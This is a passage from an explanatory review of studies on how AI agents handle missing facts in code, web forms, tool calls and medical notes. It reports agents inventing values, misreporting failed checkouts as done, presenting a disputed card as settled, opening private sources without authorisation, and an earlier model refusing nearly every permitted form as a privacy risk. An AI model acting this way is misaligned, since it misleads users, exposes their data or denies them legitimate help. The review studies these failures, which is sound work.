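The table only weakly supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that models need to ask more questions. DeepSeek asked five times as many questions as Claude without reasoning, yet both solved about 11 percentage points fewer problems than with the full text. Gemini asked more questions than there were gaps and still solved 14 points fewer. Contest problems follow familiar conventions, and the models may have seen some of the originals in training, so many of their guesses were probably right.

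To score the questions themselves, the benchmark rewards a model for reaching the gaps early:

score = Σ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), divided by the highest possible sum

Here *hᵢ* is 1 if question *i* is about a gap the model hadn't yet asked about, and 0 otherwise. If a problem has two gaps and the model asks one useless question followed by one good one, it scores 0.63 / 1.63 = 0.39. DeepSeek had the best average, 0.30. The highest possible sum covers only as many questions as the model asked, so a model that asks about one of two gaps and then starts coding gets a perfect 1. This flaw is serious because models usually failed by stopping early. On problems with two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

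Three models always asked about missing numerical precision, but none asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Deciding which duplicate to keep also requires a comparison rule. These percentages probably rest on few examples, since the rarer types of missing requirement make up a small part of the benchmark.

The programs that failed crashed, gave wrong answers or ran too slowly. Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the missing details, but two of their three examples look more like careless reading. One problem described a stack of 100 cards. After the annotators deleted the statement that the stack would never be empty, the model started with an empty stack and its program crashed, although the text still gave the number of cards. Another problem required the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string. Without the example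 that turned ABC into ABCBA, the model produced ABCCBA, although the text still specified the shortest. In the third example, the missing detail was about moves near the edge of a map, and the model resorted to a slow simulation of the whole map. Asking a question might have helped in all three cases, although the first two problems still contained the information the model needed.

Newer models still ask few questions on this benchmark. In the CONTRA study, GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of the gaps when simply prompted to ask or write code, although 59% of its questions were useful.

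### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that doesn't ask at the start may still ask later, or the user may notice a problem and step in. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer is worth at different points in a task. They gave agents 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and didn't let them ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had the fact from the start or never received it.

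The missing facts were of four kinds: goals (what the agent should deliver, such as a CSV file), inputs (where to find the data), constraints (rules such as "only last month"), and context (background knowledge). The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, and the code tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| When the fact arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, code | Input, code | Constraint, code |
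|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% | 81% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% | 74% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% | 56% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 30% helped only a quarter as much. One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, but all the models assumed JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When they learned the right format halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away several steps, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about missing inputs lost its value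 more gradually, partly because an agent can often find the right data by searching for it.

On code tasks, late answers still helped, which contradicts the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. Even after 90% of the work, telling the agent the goal recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance, and telling it the inputs or constraints recovered roughly half. A coding agent can edit what it has written and rerun the tests. But the delay raised the number of unnecessary actions before the answer arrived from 0.7 to 10.4.

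There were only 18 code tasks, so the individual figures are noisy. Some are higher than the results with full instructions. A few tasks needed only one action, which put all five messages at the same point and made the decline look less steep. The results for context in code are too erratic to use. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added for tool use.

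Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models choose when to ask, in 300 runs of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. If a missing goal needs to be clarified as early in office work as in the tool-use tasks, these questions came much too late.

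More recent evidence also favours asking early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

For two smaller models, the researchers varied when the agent could ask:

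| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Agents did worse when they could ask at any time, even though they were free to ask everything first. They probably started coding too soon. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents also confused their old assumptions with the client's later answers, which fits with the finding that they described the requirements less accurately in this condition.

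The 5% and 6% figures overstate the harm of guessing. The tests ran each program in a particular way, with particular inputs and outputs, and the agent had to learn some of those details from the client. A program could fail because the tests couldn't run it properly, even if a real client would have found it useful.

### Asking or stating assumptions

Questions helped far more in some of these studies than in others, probably mainly because the missing facts were harder to guess. CONTRA's better questions raised GPT-5.5's score on contest problems by only two points, while asking the client raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on freelance jobs from 6% to 49%. A model can fall back on conventions for a contest problem, but it can't know from its training how a particular client handles refunds. An assistant can usually write working code for a small function and state its assumptions, but it should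 ask about the client's own rules before building a whole product.

The case for going ahead is stronger in code because a wrong choice is often easy to change. If the user wanted the newest record for each customer, changing `keep="first"` to `keep="last"` takes seconds. In the cost model, this makes *r*, the time needed to fix an error the user has caught, very small, but it doesn't change *d*, the chance that the user catches it. Suppose a default has a 70% chance of being right, a missed error wastes an hour, and a caught one takes half a minute to fix. If a question takes three minutes and a flag takes 12 seconds, flagging is better only if the user catches at least 85% of the errors.

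Running the code won't necessarily expose a wrong rule, because the program still produces a tidy list of customers. Wu calls such programs "working-but-wrong". Tests that the assistant writes from the same assumption will pass too. Showing the user a result that depends on the rule would help more, such as two records for the same customer and the one the program kept.

Wu argues that stated assumptions have an advantage over questions because they describe what the model actually decided, rather than what might matter. AssumptionMiner lists the assumptions beside the code and links each one to the lines it affects. When the user changes an assumption, the system rewrites only those lines, but it doesn't always handle the effects on the rest of the program. Finding the assumptions is also still difficult. The best open-source setup scored 0.66 out of 1 for naming the same decisions as the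 reference list.

Coding agents rarely give their users this kind of information unprompted. In the CONTRA study, Fang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on 40 small changes to Python projects and examined the 70 decisions it reported. The agent said what the request had left open in only 4.3% of these reports and mentioned an alternative in 7.1%. The researchers then added a plugin in which a separate run of Claude Opus 5 reviews the finished code without seeing the agent's own report, and the figures rose to 59.7% and 47.8%. Of all the decisions the plugin collected, 44% came only from the independent review.

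In one demonstration, the agent's task was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent reported that Brotli now worked when available, but didn't mention that this needed a newer version of another library than the project required. Some users would therefore follow the documentation and not get Brotli. The plugin listed this among five decisions for the developer to check. The coding cost $0.47, and the review and a background test added $0.23. The study didn't measure the developer's time, which matters more than these amounts.

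Going ahead without a missing fact is much riskier when the code changes something the user can't easily restore. If the user hasn't said what counts as a duplicate, writing a function that returns a new customer list without duplicates is safe, but running a script that deletes them from a company's live database may not be. The assistant can still write the script and run it in a mode that only lists the records it would delete. Before deleting anything, it should get the user's answer and make sure there is a backup.

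A migration, which moves data into a new structure, can gradually become irreversible. Suppose the assistant merges all customer accounts that share an email address, and a couple's two accounts become one. On the first day, restoring the backup undoes the mistake. A month later, the couple have placed new orders under the merged account, and someone has to work out which of them bought what.

In a long unattended run, nobody reads a flag until the end, so the agent should ask its questions before it starts. Some gaps will remain. In SWE-Clar, the models typically stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Where the agent has to guess, it can make the guess easier to correct by putting it in one place in the code. For example, if the import, billing and mailing code all call the same function to recognise a duplicate, the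 user can change the rule once instead of correcting three copies and possibly missing one.

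## Forms and tool calls: required fields with no known value

A coding agent that has to guess can at least put the guess where the user can change it later. An agent filling in a web form has far fewer options. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a birthday cake from a bakery's website. The order form has a required yes-or-no question, "Does anyone have a nut allergy?", and the user hasn't mentioned allergies.

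Most of the six responses fail here. The agent can't hedge because every available answer is definite, and it can't leave the field blank because the website would reject the form. Offering alternatives would mean ordering two cakes. The agent can tick "no" and tell the user about the assumption afterwards, but the bakery sees only the tick and may bake the cake before the user reads the note. The remaining options are to choose a default without telling the user, ask the user, or stop before placing the order.

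Text boxes are easier to handle, because the agent can often type "not stated". This works if a person at the bakery reads the order, but a program that requires a phone number may reject the words or, worse, store them as the phone number.

### When the form is at fault

People also enter meaningless values just to get past a required field. *Learning-Based Relaxation of Completeness Requirements for Data Entry Forms* (Belgacem, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies fields that a form still marks as required although they don't apply to some of the people filling it in. A charity with no tax number, for example, may have to enter a dash or a row of zeros in a required tax number field. The paper's system, LACQUER, uses earlier submissions to learn when people had to enter meaningless values, and makes the field optional for later users in the same situation. It could prevent between 20% and 64%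 of these values, depending on the dataset.

A row of zeros in a required field at least shows that nobody had a real answer. If a language model invents a tax number that looks genuine, people who use the data later have no reason to doubt it.

Sometimes the best remedy is to change the form. If the bakery added an "I don't know" option to its allergy question, the agent could answer truthfully and the bakery could phone the customer. An agent can't change someone else's website, but a developer who builds tools for an agent can decide which fields are required and whether they accept an unknown value.

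### Required parameters in tool calls

A tool's fields are called parameters. The developer describes them in a schema, which lists the type of value each one takes and which of them every call must include. A simplified schema for the restaurant booking might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "parameters": {
    "restaurant": {"type": "string"},
    "time": {"type": "string"},
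    "party_size": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12},
    "note": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["restaurant", "time", "party_size"]
}
```

The software that receives the call can check it against the schema. A call fails if the party size is missing or is "several". A party size of 4 passes, whether the user gave that number or the model made it up. A developer who sees few rejected calls therefore can't conclude that the values are right.

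Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, tested whether models call tools only when they should. Their benchmark distinguishes four behaviours: calling a tool, asking the user for a missing detail, saying that the available tools can't do the job, and answering without a tool. For the booking at Rossi's, the assistant should ask about the party size. If its only tool reports the weather, it should say that it can't make the booking. Ross and colleagues found that even leading tool-calling models had a lot of room to improve. Tests of tool use had mostly measured whether models made the right call, so a model could do well on them without learning when not to make one.

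*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi et al., EMNLP 2025) examined instructions that real users had given to models with tools. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, from the problems they found, including missing details, ambiguous references, mistakes, and requests that no available tool could fulfil. When a required value was missing, models tended to make one up. The researchers attribute this to training models to predict the next piece of text. That is plausible, since nearly every tool call in a model's training data is complete, but their results don't establish the cause. Prompting models to ask whenever an instruction was unclear worked better than the existing tool-use methods tested.

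Both studies used models that are now old. The tendency to fill gaps has weakened in some newer models, but it has not disappeared.

### An invented identifier in a factory

An invented value is especially dangerous when the tool accepts it without returning an error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from the development of a factory analytics system that ran on simulated data. A user asked the agent for trends in non-conformances (parts or processes that failed to meet their specification) at the bonding station. The agent used the model Qwen3-32B and had access to the correct data and query templates.

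The query needed the bonding station's identifier, and the agent wrote "BOND-1". No station had that identifier. The bonding station, the fourth of six on the line, was S4. The query returned no rows, and the agent took this to mean that there had been no failures. It reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

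The agent could have found the identifier in the plant's equipment list without asking the user. The tool also made the mistake harder to notice by returning the same empty result for a nonexistent station as for one with a perfect record. An error message such as "There is no station called BOND-1" would probably have led the agent to check the list.

Chethan then ran an experiment with 72 tool calls across simulated operations in six industries, including aerospace, pharmaceuticals and food. When the agent could enter any text as an identifier, it invented 43% of the identifiers it entered. When the tool accepted only identifiers from a detailed description of the plant, the figure fell to 0%.

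The 0% is close to guaranteed, since an agent can't invent an identifier if it has to choose from a list. It can still choose the wrong one, such as S3, which is valid but belongs to the riveting station. A closed list can even force the agent to commit to a wrong identifier if a user asks about a painting station and the plant has none, so the list needs an option such as "none of these". The 43% comes from one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents invent identifiers. The fix is still worth making because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model.

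### One missing answer on a form

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft taught a family of small models to fill in web forms. The models work from browser screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would. One example from the form-filling data shows how an agent should handle a single missing answer.

A user, Amanda Foster, asks the agent to submit a performance review of Olga Petrova. She wants the review partly anonymous, with her name visible only to the team lead. Every rating should be "Meets expectations" except innovation, which should be "Unacceptable". The agent enters both names, sets the anonymity and fills in the ratings. It then reaches a required text box for what Petrova could do better.

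Foster hasn't said what comment to enter. The agent could easily have written something plausible about innovation, but it tells her about the question and asks, "What exact comment would you like me to enter there?" It says a short sentence or some bullet points would do, and that it will submit the form afterwards. The simulated user playing Foster supplies a comment. The agent enters it word for word and submits the form without asking again, because the original request had authorised that.

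The agent uses everything the user gave it, then asks for one fact. Copying the comment exactly also matters, because rewording Foster's criticism of a colleague could change its meaning.

To teach this behaviour, Awadallah and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the user had authorised the irreversible step, fully specified the task and given the personal details the form required. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight types of task, four of which are shown in the table.

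| Request | What is missing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Permission, travel details and personal details | Ask for the required facts on each page, then ask for permission to submit |
| Register for a particular workshop, with name, email and phone number | Permission | Fill in everything, then ask for permission to submit |
| Sign up on a website, with name, email and permission to submit | Some details of the task | Ask for those details, then submit |
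| Send a contact form, with the topic, personal details and permission to submit | Nothing | Fill in everything and submit without a pause |

The researchers built tasks of these types from 133 real forms made with the online service Tally. GPT-5.4 filled in the forms, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the user, supplying missing details or permission when asked. The researchers then used automated checks to select runs for training the smaller models. The agent had to complete the task correctly, without many wasted steps, and pause wherever the type of task required it. They included the third check because a run could pass the first two even if the agent had made up the user's information.

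This left 8,505 runs, and in 71% of them the agent asked the user at least one question. The models learn from the other 29% when to go ahead without asking.

When users had supplied all the required information and authorised submission, an earlier model, Fara-7B, completed 0% of the forms because it refused nearly every one as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new data completed roughly 80%. The training therefore reduced needless refusals, but this result doesn't measure how often the model asks when a fact is missing.

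WebTailBench, a set of tasks on live websites, provides some indirect evidence on this. Among runs that contained errors, 6.6% of those by the smallest Fara-1.5 model had an error in a category that includes making up the user's information, compared with 2.3% for the largest and 0.2% for GPT-5.4. No user was available in these tests, and whenever a Fara model asked a question, it received a standard reply telling it to continue without making anything up.

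An earlier version of this benchmark penalised agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even when they could only have continued by inventing the details. Awadallah and colleagues changed the scoring so that stopping there counts as a success.

### Purchases and other actions

A correct guess looks the same in the final result as a fact the agent obtained. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) checks both the result and whether the agent had acquired the facts it needed. Its tasks are versions of 63 work-related tasks, such as placing orders and rescheduling meetings, with missing, redundant or conflicting information. The agent could search the files and question a simulated user.

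On 23 of the simpler tasks, in the mildest version with missing information, seven of the nine models tested did as follows:

| Model | Facts requested per task | Tasks passed | Passed with the necessary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.0 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| HY4 | 0.6 | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 78.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.4 | 69.6% | 39.1% |
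| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 52.2% | 26.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.2 | 52.2% | 21.7% |

Gemini passed 18 of the 23 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 19, but Gemini lacked some of the necessary facts in eight of its successes, while Astra had them in all of its successes. Across all the simpler tasks with imperfect information, 22.7% of successes lacked the necessary facts. Lacking facts doesn't always mean that the agent should have asked the user, since it may only have failed to read a file.

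In one failure, a purchase had to go on a designated card, but the user's information about the purchase conflicted. HY4 charged a Discover card without asking, and its final message called this "the designated Discover card", as if the user had settled the matter. HY4 failed the benchmark's payment check, although it had passed the same task when the information was complete. The value was in dispute rather than missing, but the agent still had no value it could safely enter.

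In another task, a camping purchase depended on whether to count supplies that a friend, Sam, had conditionally promised. GPT-5.5 ordered four sleeping pads and reported that it hadn't counted Sam's promise. This report was more honest than HY4's message, but it came after the order had gone through. In both cases, asking the user before paying would have let them prevent the mistake.

Agents also asked for facts that were already in their files. Kimi K3 asked which address was Grant's confirmed home address, although a file gave the confirmed destination for Grant's purchase. HY4 asked whether to notify people about rescheduled meetings, although that instruction was in a document. Most users would probably rather answer an unnecessary question about an address than have the wrong card charged, but when an agent often asks such questions, its users learn to reply without thinking.

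HY4 made both kinds of mistake, so making it generally more cautious or more confident wouldn't fix the problem. The agent needs to check its files for each value before deciding whether to ask.

Agents have more to ask about when users describe a task in their own words. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks, such as finding a restaurant or hiring a freelancer. Each task came in its original wording and in four versions from simulated users with different backgrounds, who might leave out requirements or add their own. Agents could ask up to five questions. On average, they met 68.9% of the requirements with the original wording and 44.1% with the users' versions.

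The models differed greatly in how often they asked the simulated users anything:

| Model | Asked in information tasks | Asked in action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Even the higher figures overstate how often the agents looked for missing facts. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest concerned no requirement at all. In action tasks, many questions only asked for confirmation. Agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% of runs where the user told them to act.

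It is unclear whether more questions would have helped. Li and colleagues reran the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. With the users' versions, it met 42.1% of requirements, down from 43.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On action tasks in the original wording, which already contained everything it needed, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%.

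Much of the harm came from the simulated users' answers. In the main experiment, 78% of these answers added details that the task didn't contain, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The original version passed without a question. A real person would usually know which year they meant, so the experiment gives little evidence about asking real people. But it shows that requiring a question can do harm when the request is already complete.

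Better questions would not have prevented most of the losses. In 59.9% of the runs that scored below the original version, the agent got something wrong that the user had asked for. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent rightly stopped before the last step, but the benchmark counted this as a failure.

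An agent may not tell the user that a fact is still unresolved. In one travel task, the user hadn't stated the year and Gemini 3.8 Flash assumed 2025. The passenger form failed, but the agent told the user that it had arranged the checkout. Simulated users believed that 56% of the failed action tasks were done when they read the agent's final message, and 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. In some of these tasks the user had asked for a draft, but a user who wants to know whether an order went through should check the confirmation page.

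### Looking up what the user did not offer

An agent can also fill a field from a source it shouldn't use. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The user gave the agent a summary that lacked one value the form required. The agent could find the value in other files or account pages, but the user hadn't authorised it to use those for the task.

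Agents built on all three tested frameworks opened such sources. They often submitted more than the missing value, including details about relatives and travel companions. Among completed tasks, the average disclosure score was 36.2% of the maximum for the user's own information and 38.6% for other people's. The test websites encouraged users to volunteer extra details, so the scores would probably be lower on ordinary forms. When the summary was complete and the website was ordinary, agents succeeded in 83.3% of runs without any unauthorised disclosure.

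Three models filled the gap in the job application with an invented email address in every run. They disclosed no private information, but the addresses failed validation and none of the applications succeeded. A real website might accept an invented address that looks right, and the applicant would never receive the employer's reply. Cheong and colleagues suggest that models invent email addresses because the format is predictable, and are more likely to search for an order number because it is harder to guess.

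They considered three kinds of defence:

| Defence | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent which sources it may open and which fields it may submit | Reduced disclosure in most scenarios | Task success fell from 52.8% to 29.8%, and agents still opened private sources |
| Have a second model compare the form with the user's summary just before submission, and clear unsupported optional fields | Disclosure scores fell from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's information and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's, with no loss of task success | Doesn't check required fields |
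| Ask the user to approve the finished form | Not measured | Comes after the agent has read the private sources, when the form already looks complete |

The second defence works well for optional fields, but it skips required ones because clearing them would make the submission fail. An agent can therefore still put private information into a required field. In some runs, GPT-5.4 filled in a required field about professional experience using an employer's name and a job title from outside the summary.

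A safer design would block the agent from opening a new source until the user agrees. The user can answer a question like "May I look in your order history for the order number?" in a few seconds, and doesn't have to find the number. Asking first also lets the user refuse before the agent has read the page.

### A rule for one field

An agent can handle each field by trying six steps in order and stopping at the first that applies. Suppose a user writes, "Order a chocolate cake from the bakery for Priya's party this Saturday. There'll be twenty of us." The user has also let the agent use the contact details in their profile for orders.

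| Step | What the agent does | Field on the bakery's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Given | Enters the value the user stated | Flavour: chocolate |
| 2. Derivable | Works the value out from what the user stated | Size: large, because the website says that a large cake serves 20 to 25 |
| 3. Authorised lookup | Finds the value in a source the user has allowed for this purpose | Phone number: from the user's profile |
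| 4. Optional | Leaves the field blank | "How did you hear about us?" |
| 5. Ask | Asks the user for the value | "Does anyone have a nut allergy?" |
| 6. Stop | Saves the order without submitting it, and says which value is missing | The allergy question, if the user doesn't reply or doesn't know |

A value counts as derivable only if the facts allow only one answer. An agent ordering a chocolate cake can turn "this Saturday" into a date, but it can't infer from the order that nobody has a nut allergy. Nor should it answer "no" because the user's files don't mention one. Ticking "yes" would be the safer guess, but it might change the recipe or the price, and it would still tell the bakery something the user never said.

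An agent should sometimes ask about an optional field. If the form has a box for a message on the cake, leaving it blank produces a plain cake, which the user may not want at a birthday party. Since the agent already has to ask about allergies, it can ask about the message at the same time. Where the website allows it, the agent should go through the whole form before asking anything, so that it doesn't interrupt the user on every page.

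The rule determines what to enter, but the agent also needs permission to submit. A user who says "Order a chocolate cake" has given permission for an ordinary purchase. If the large cake costs $300, the user probably didn't have that in mind, so the agent should confirm the price before paying.

In a non-interactive setting, the agent skips the fifth step and stops. It should then return an error that names the missing field, such as "nut allergy: no value given", so that the calling program can pass the question to someone who knows the answer.

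## Summaries and records: details the source never gave

Trying to write fluent prose can lead a writer to add details the source didn't give, even though a summary has no required fields to fill. Suppose an assistant summarises a voicemail for a property manager: "It's Alex in flat 6. The boiler's off again, and the engineer came yesterday." A smooth summary would be "Alex said that his boiler failed again on Tuesday, after the engineer's visit." The voicemail doesn't give Alex's sex or the day the boiler failed, and the engineer may have come because the boiler had already failed. The summary could have avoided all three assumptions by saying that Alex's boiler is off again and that the engineer came the day before the message.

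A record's template can add pressure to fill in every section, as with the "Injuries" heading in the incident report. Many medical notes follow a format called SOAP, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds or measures (objective), the assessment and the plan. The "Objective" heading can lead a system to add findings even if the doctor hasn't examined anyone. Much of the evidence on how AI systems handle this comes from medical scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check and sign.

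### An audit of three medical scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript. They were told to reject an alleged error if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total. Because several searches could find the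 same error, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Two doctors checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, who co-wrote the study, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent doctor upheld all 12 in another sample. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real errors. Those 13 aren't typical rejects, because the models had rated them highly important before rejecting them, but they suggest that 31.3% is a conservative figure.

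Four groups of findings concern facts that the consultation didn't supply:

| Missing fact | Example of what a scribe wrote | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's name or sex | Named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug, when the real name was inaudible | 93 | 34 |
| The date when a symptom began | Turned "yesterday" into August 9, 2026 | 44 | 17 |
| Physical examination findings | Described a rash as if the doctor had seen it, after a telephone call | 42 | 10 |
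| The year when a symptom began | Turned "last December" into December 2025 | 21 | 2 |

Several notes described a patient of unstated sex as a woman, whereas translation systems mostly default to the masculine. The date in the table came from the day the researchers ran the recording through the product. A scribe in a clinic would have the appointment date and could date "yesterday" correctly.

Two of the three products invented examinations for telephone calls. In the call about the rash, the doctor had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The largest group of findings, on allergies and medication, mostly involves facts that the scribes dropped or distorted, but it also includes an invented allergy. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. In a suspected heart attack, that error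 could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs.

None of the products had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the invented identities and the dates that replaced words like "yesterday". The rate fell to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 notes had no other verified failure. They caution against expecting this rate from a scribe connected to patient records, since a record might prevent other errors too. But a record wouldn't show what an inaudible patient had said, or supply examination findings for a telephone call.

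The researchers counted invented details but not the times a scribe marked something as unknown, so the audit can't show how often the scribes handled a gap well. The 93 findings about identity could come from products that nearly always guess or from products that usually leave the name blank. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing, although they note that British regulators rely on that review when they decide not to treat such scribes as medical devices.

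The audit had no notes written by doctors for comparison, and doctors also record examinations that didn't happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits. They confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes said the doctors had examined, counting only entries observers could have verified. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly ones that mattered less. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers couldn't confirm 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 abdominal or genital examinations. Berdahl and colleagues suspect that the cause is text the software fills in automatically, so the pressure to complete a template seems to affect people as well as models.

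### Whether to count inference as invention

A medical note is supposed to contain more than a transcript does. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that many evaluations wrongly treat ordinary medical reasoning as hallucination. They work for Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software. In their main example, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor orders tests and never says "peptic ulcer", but listing it as a likely diagnosis is part of what the note is for.

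In one study, a language model wrote notes from 100 transcripts, and two AI judges checked them for hallucinated claims. One flagged every claim that the transcript didn't state explicitly. The other accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up medical terms and drug names. The average rate of hallucinated claims was 35.2% according to the literal judge, 9.1% according to the judge that allowed inference, and 10.4% according to human annotators.

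The literal judge flagged some terms that added no facts, such as "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting". Removing these false alarms is a clear improvement. The harder cases are claims that add information, such as a diagnosis not named in the source, the stock phrase "Alert, in no acute distress", or a suggestion to consider a specialist referral if the symptoms persist. The second judge accepted all of these.

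The similar averages don't show that this judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims, and the sample note printed in the paper gives some reason to doubt it. The note lists the patient as 54 with a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the transcript gives no age and mentions only about 15 years of smoking. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the note's figure is based on an unstated assumption that the patient smoked a pack a day. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison for this patient includes neither detail. It lists two fabrications as caught by both judges, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the printed note.

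Fox and colleagues also tested how much the reviewer's instructions matter, using 1,295 of their candidate errors from 115 notes. They kept the model and the evidence the same and changed only the instruction:

| Study | Instruction to the reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | Flag any claim the transcript doesn't state | 35.2% of claims flagged |
| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | Accept reasonable medical inference | 9.1% of claims flagged |
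| *One note in three* | Reject the alleged error if that is at all defensible | 9.3% of candidates verified |
| *One note in three* | Keep the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 79.0% of candidates verified |

The percentages from the two studies aren't comparable, because one covers all the claims in a note and the other covers only claims that a model already suspected. Within the audit, changing the instruction raised the share of notes with a verified error from 27.8% to 96.5%. With the demanding instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5 alone.

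An error rate for a scribe therefore means little unless we know what the reviewers were told to count as an error. The audit's reviewers were told to excuse "justified clinical inference", as Vachhani and colleagues recommend, so its 31.3% figure is not just a result of literal reading. The invented names and examinations still counted as errors under that instruction.

### Where reasonable inference ends

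Suppose a patient phones about a mild stomach ache and the note includes "Abdomen soft, not tender". That may well describe the patient's abdomen, but the entry is false regardless, because it also means that somebody pressed on the abdomen when nobody did. This differs from a translator's guess that a nurse is a woman, which may turn out to be right.

A physical exam finding that the model inferred can also mislead the next doctor. If the patient's pain gets worse overnight, a record of a soft abdomen the day before suggests a sudden change. The model inferred the soft abdomen from the patient's mild complaint, so the finding adds no information, but it looks like separate evidence that the problem was mild.

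An inferred diagnosis is different because it is a conclusion from facts the note also lists. A reader can check the reasoning, and the doctor who signs the note knows whether they agree. The note should still call the diagnosis probable if the doctor hasn't named it.

A workable rule is that a system should report an event, such as an examination, a measurement, a piece of advice or a decision, only if the source shows that it took place. The system can also include a conclusion drawn from facts in the source, as long as it labels it as one. The audit found a temperature that a patient had taken at home listed among the doctor's own measurements. By this rule, it belongs with what the patient reported.

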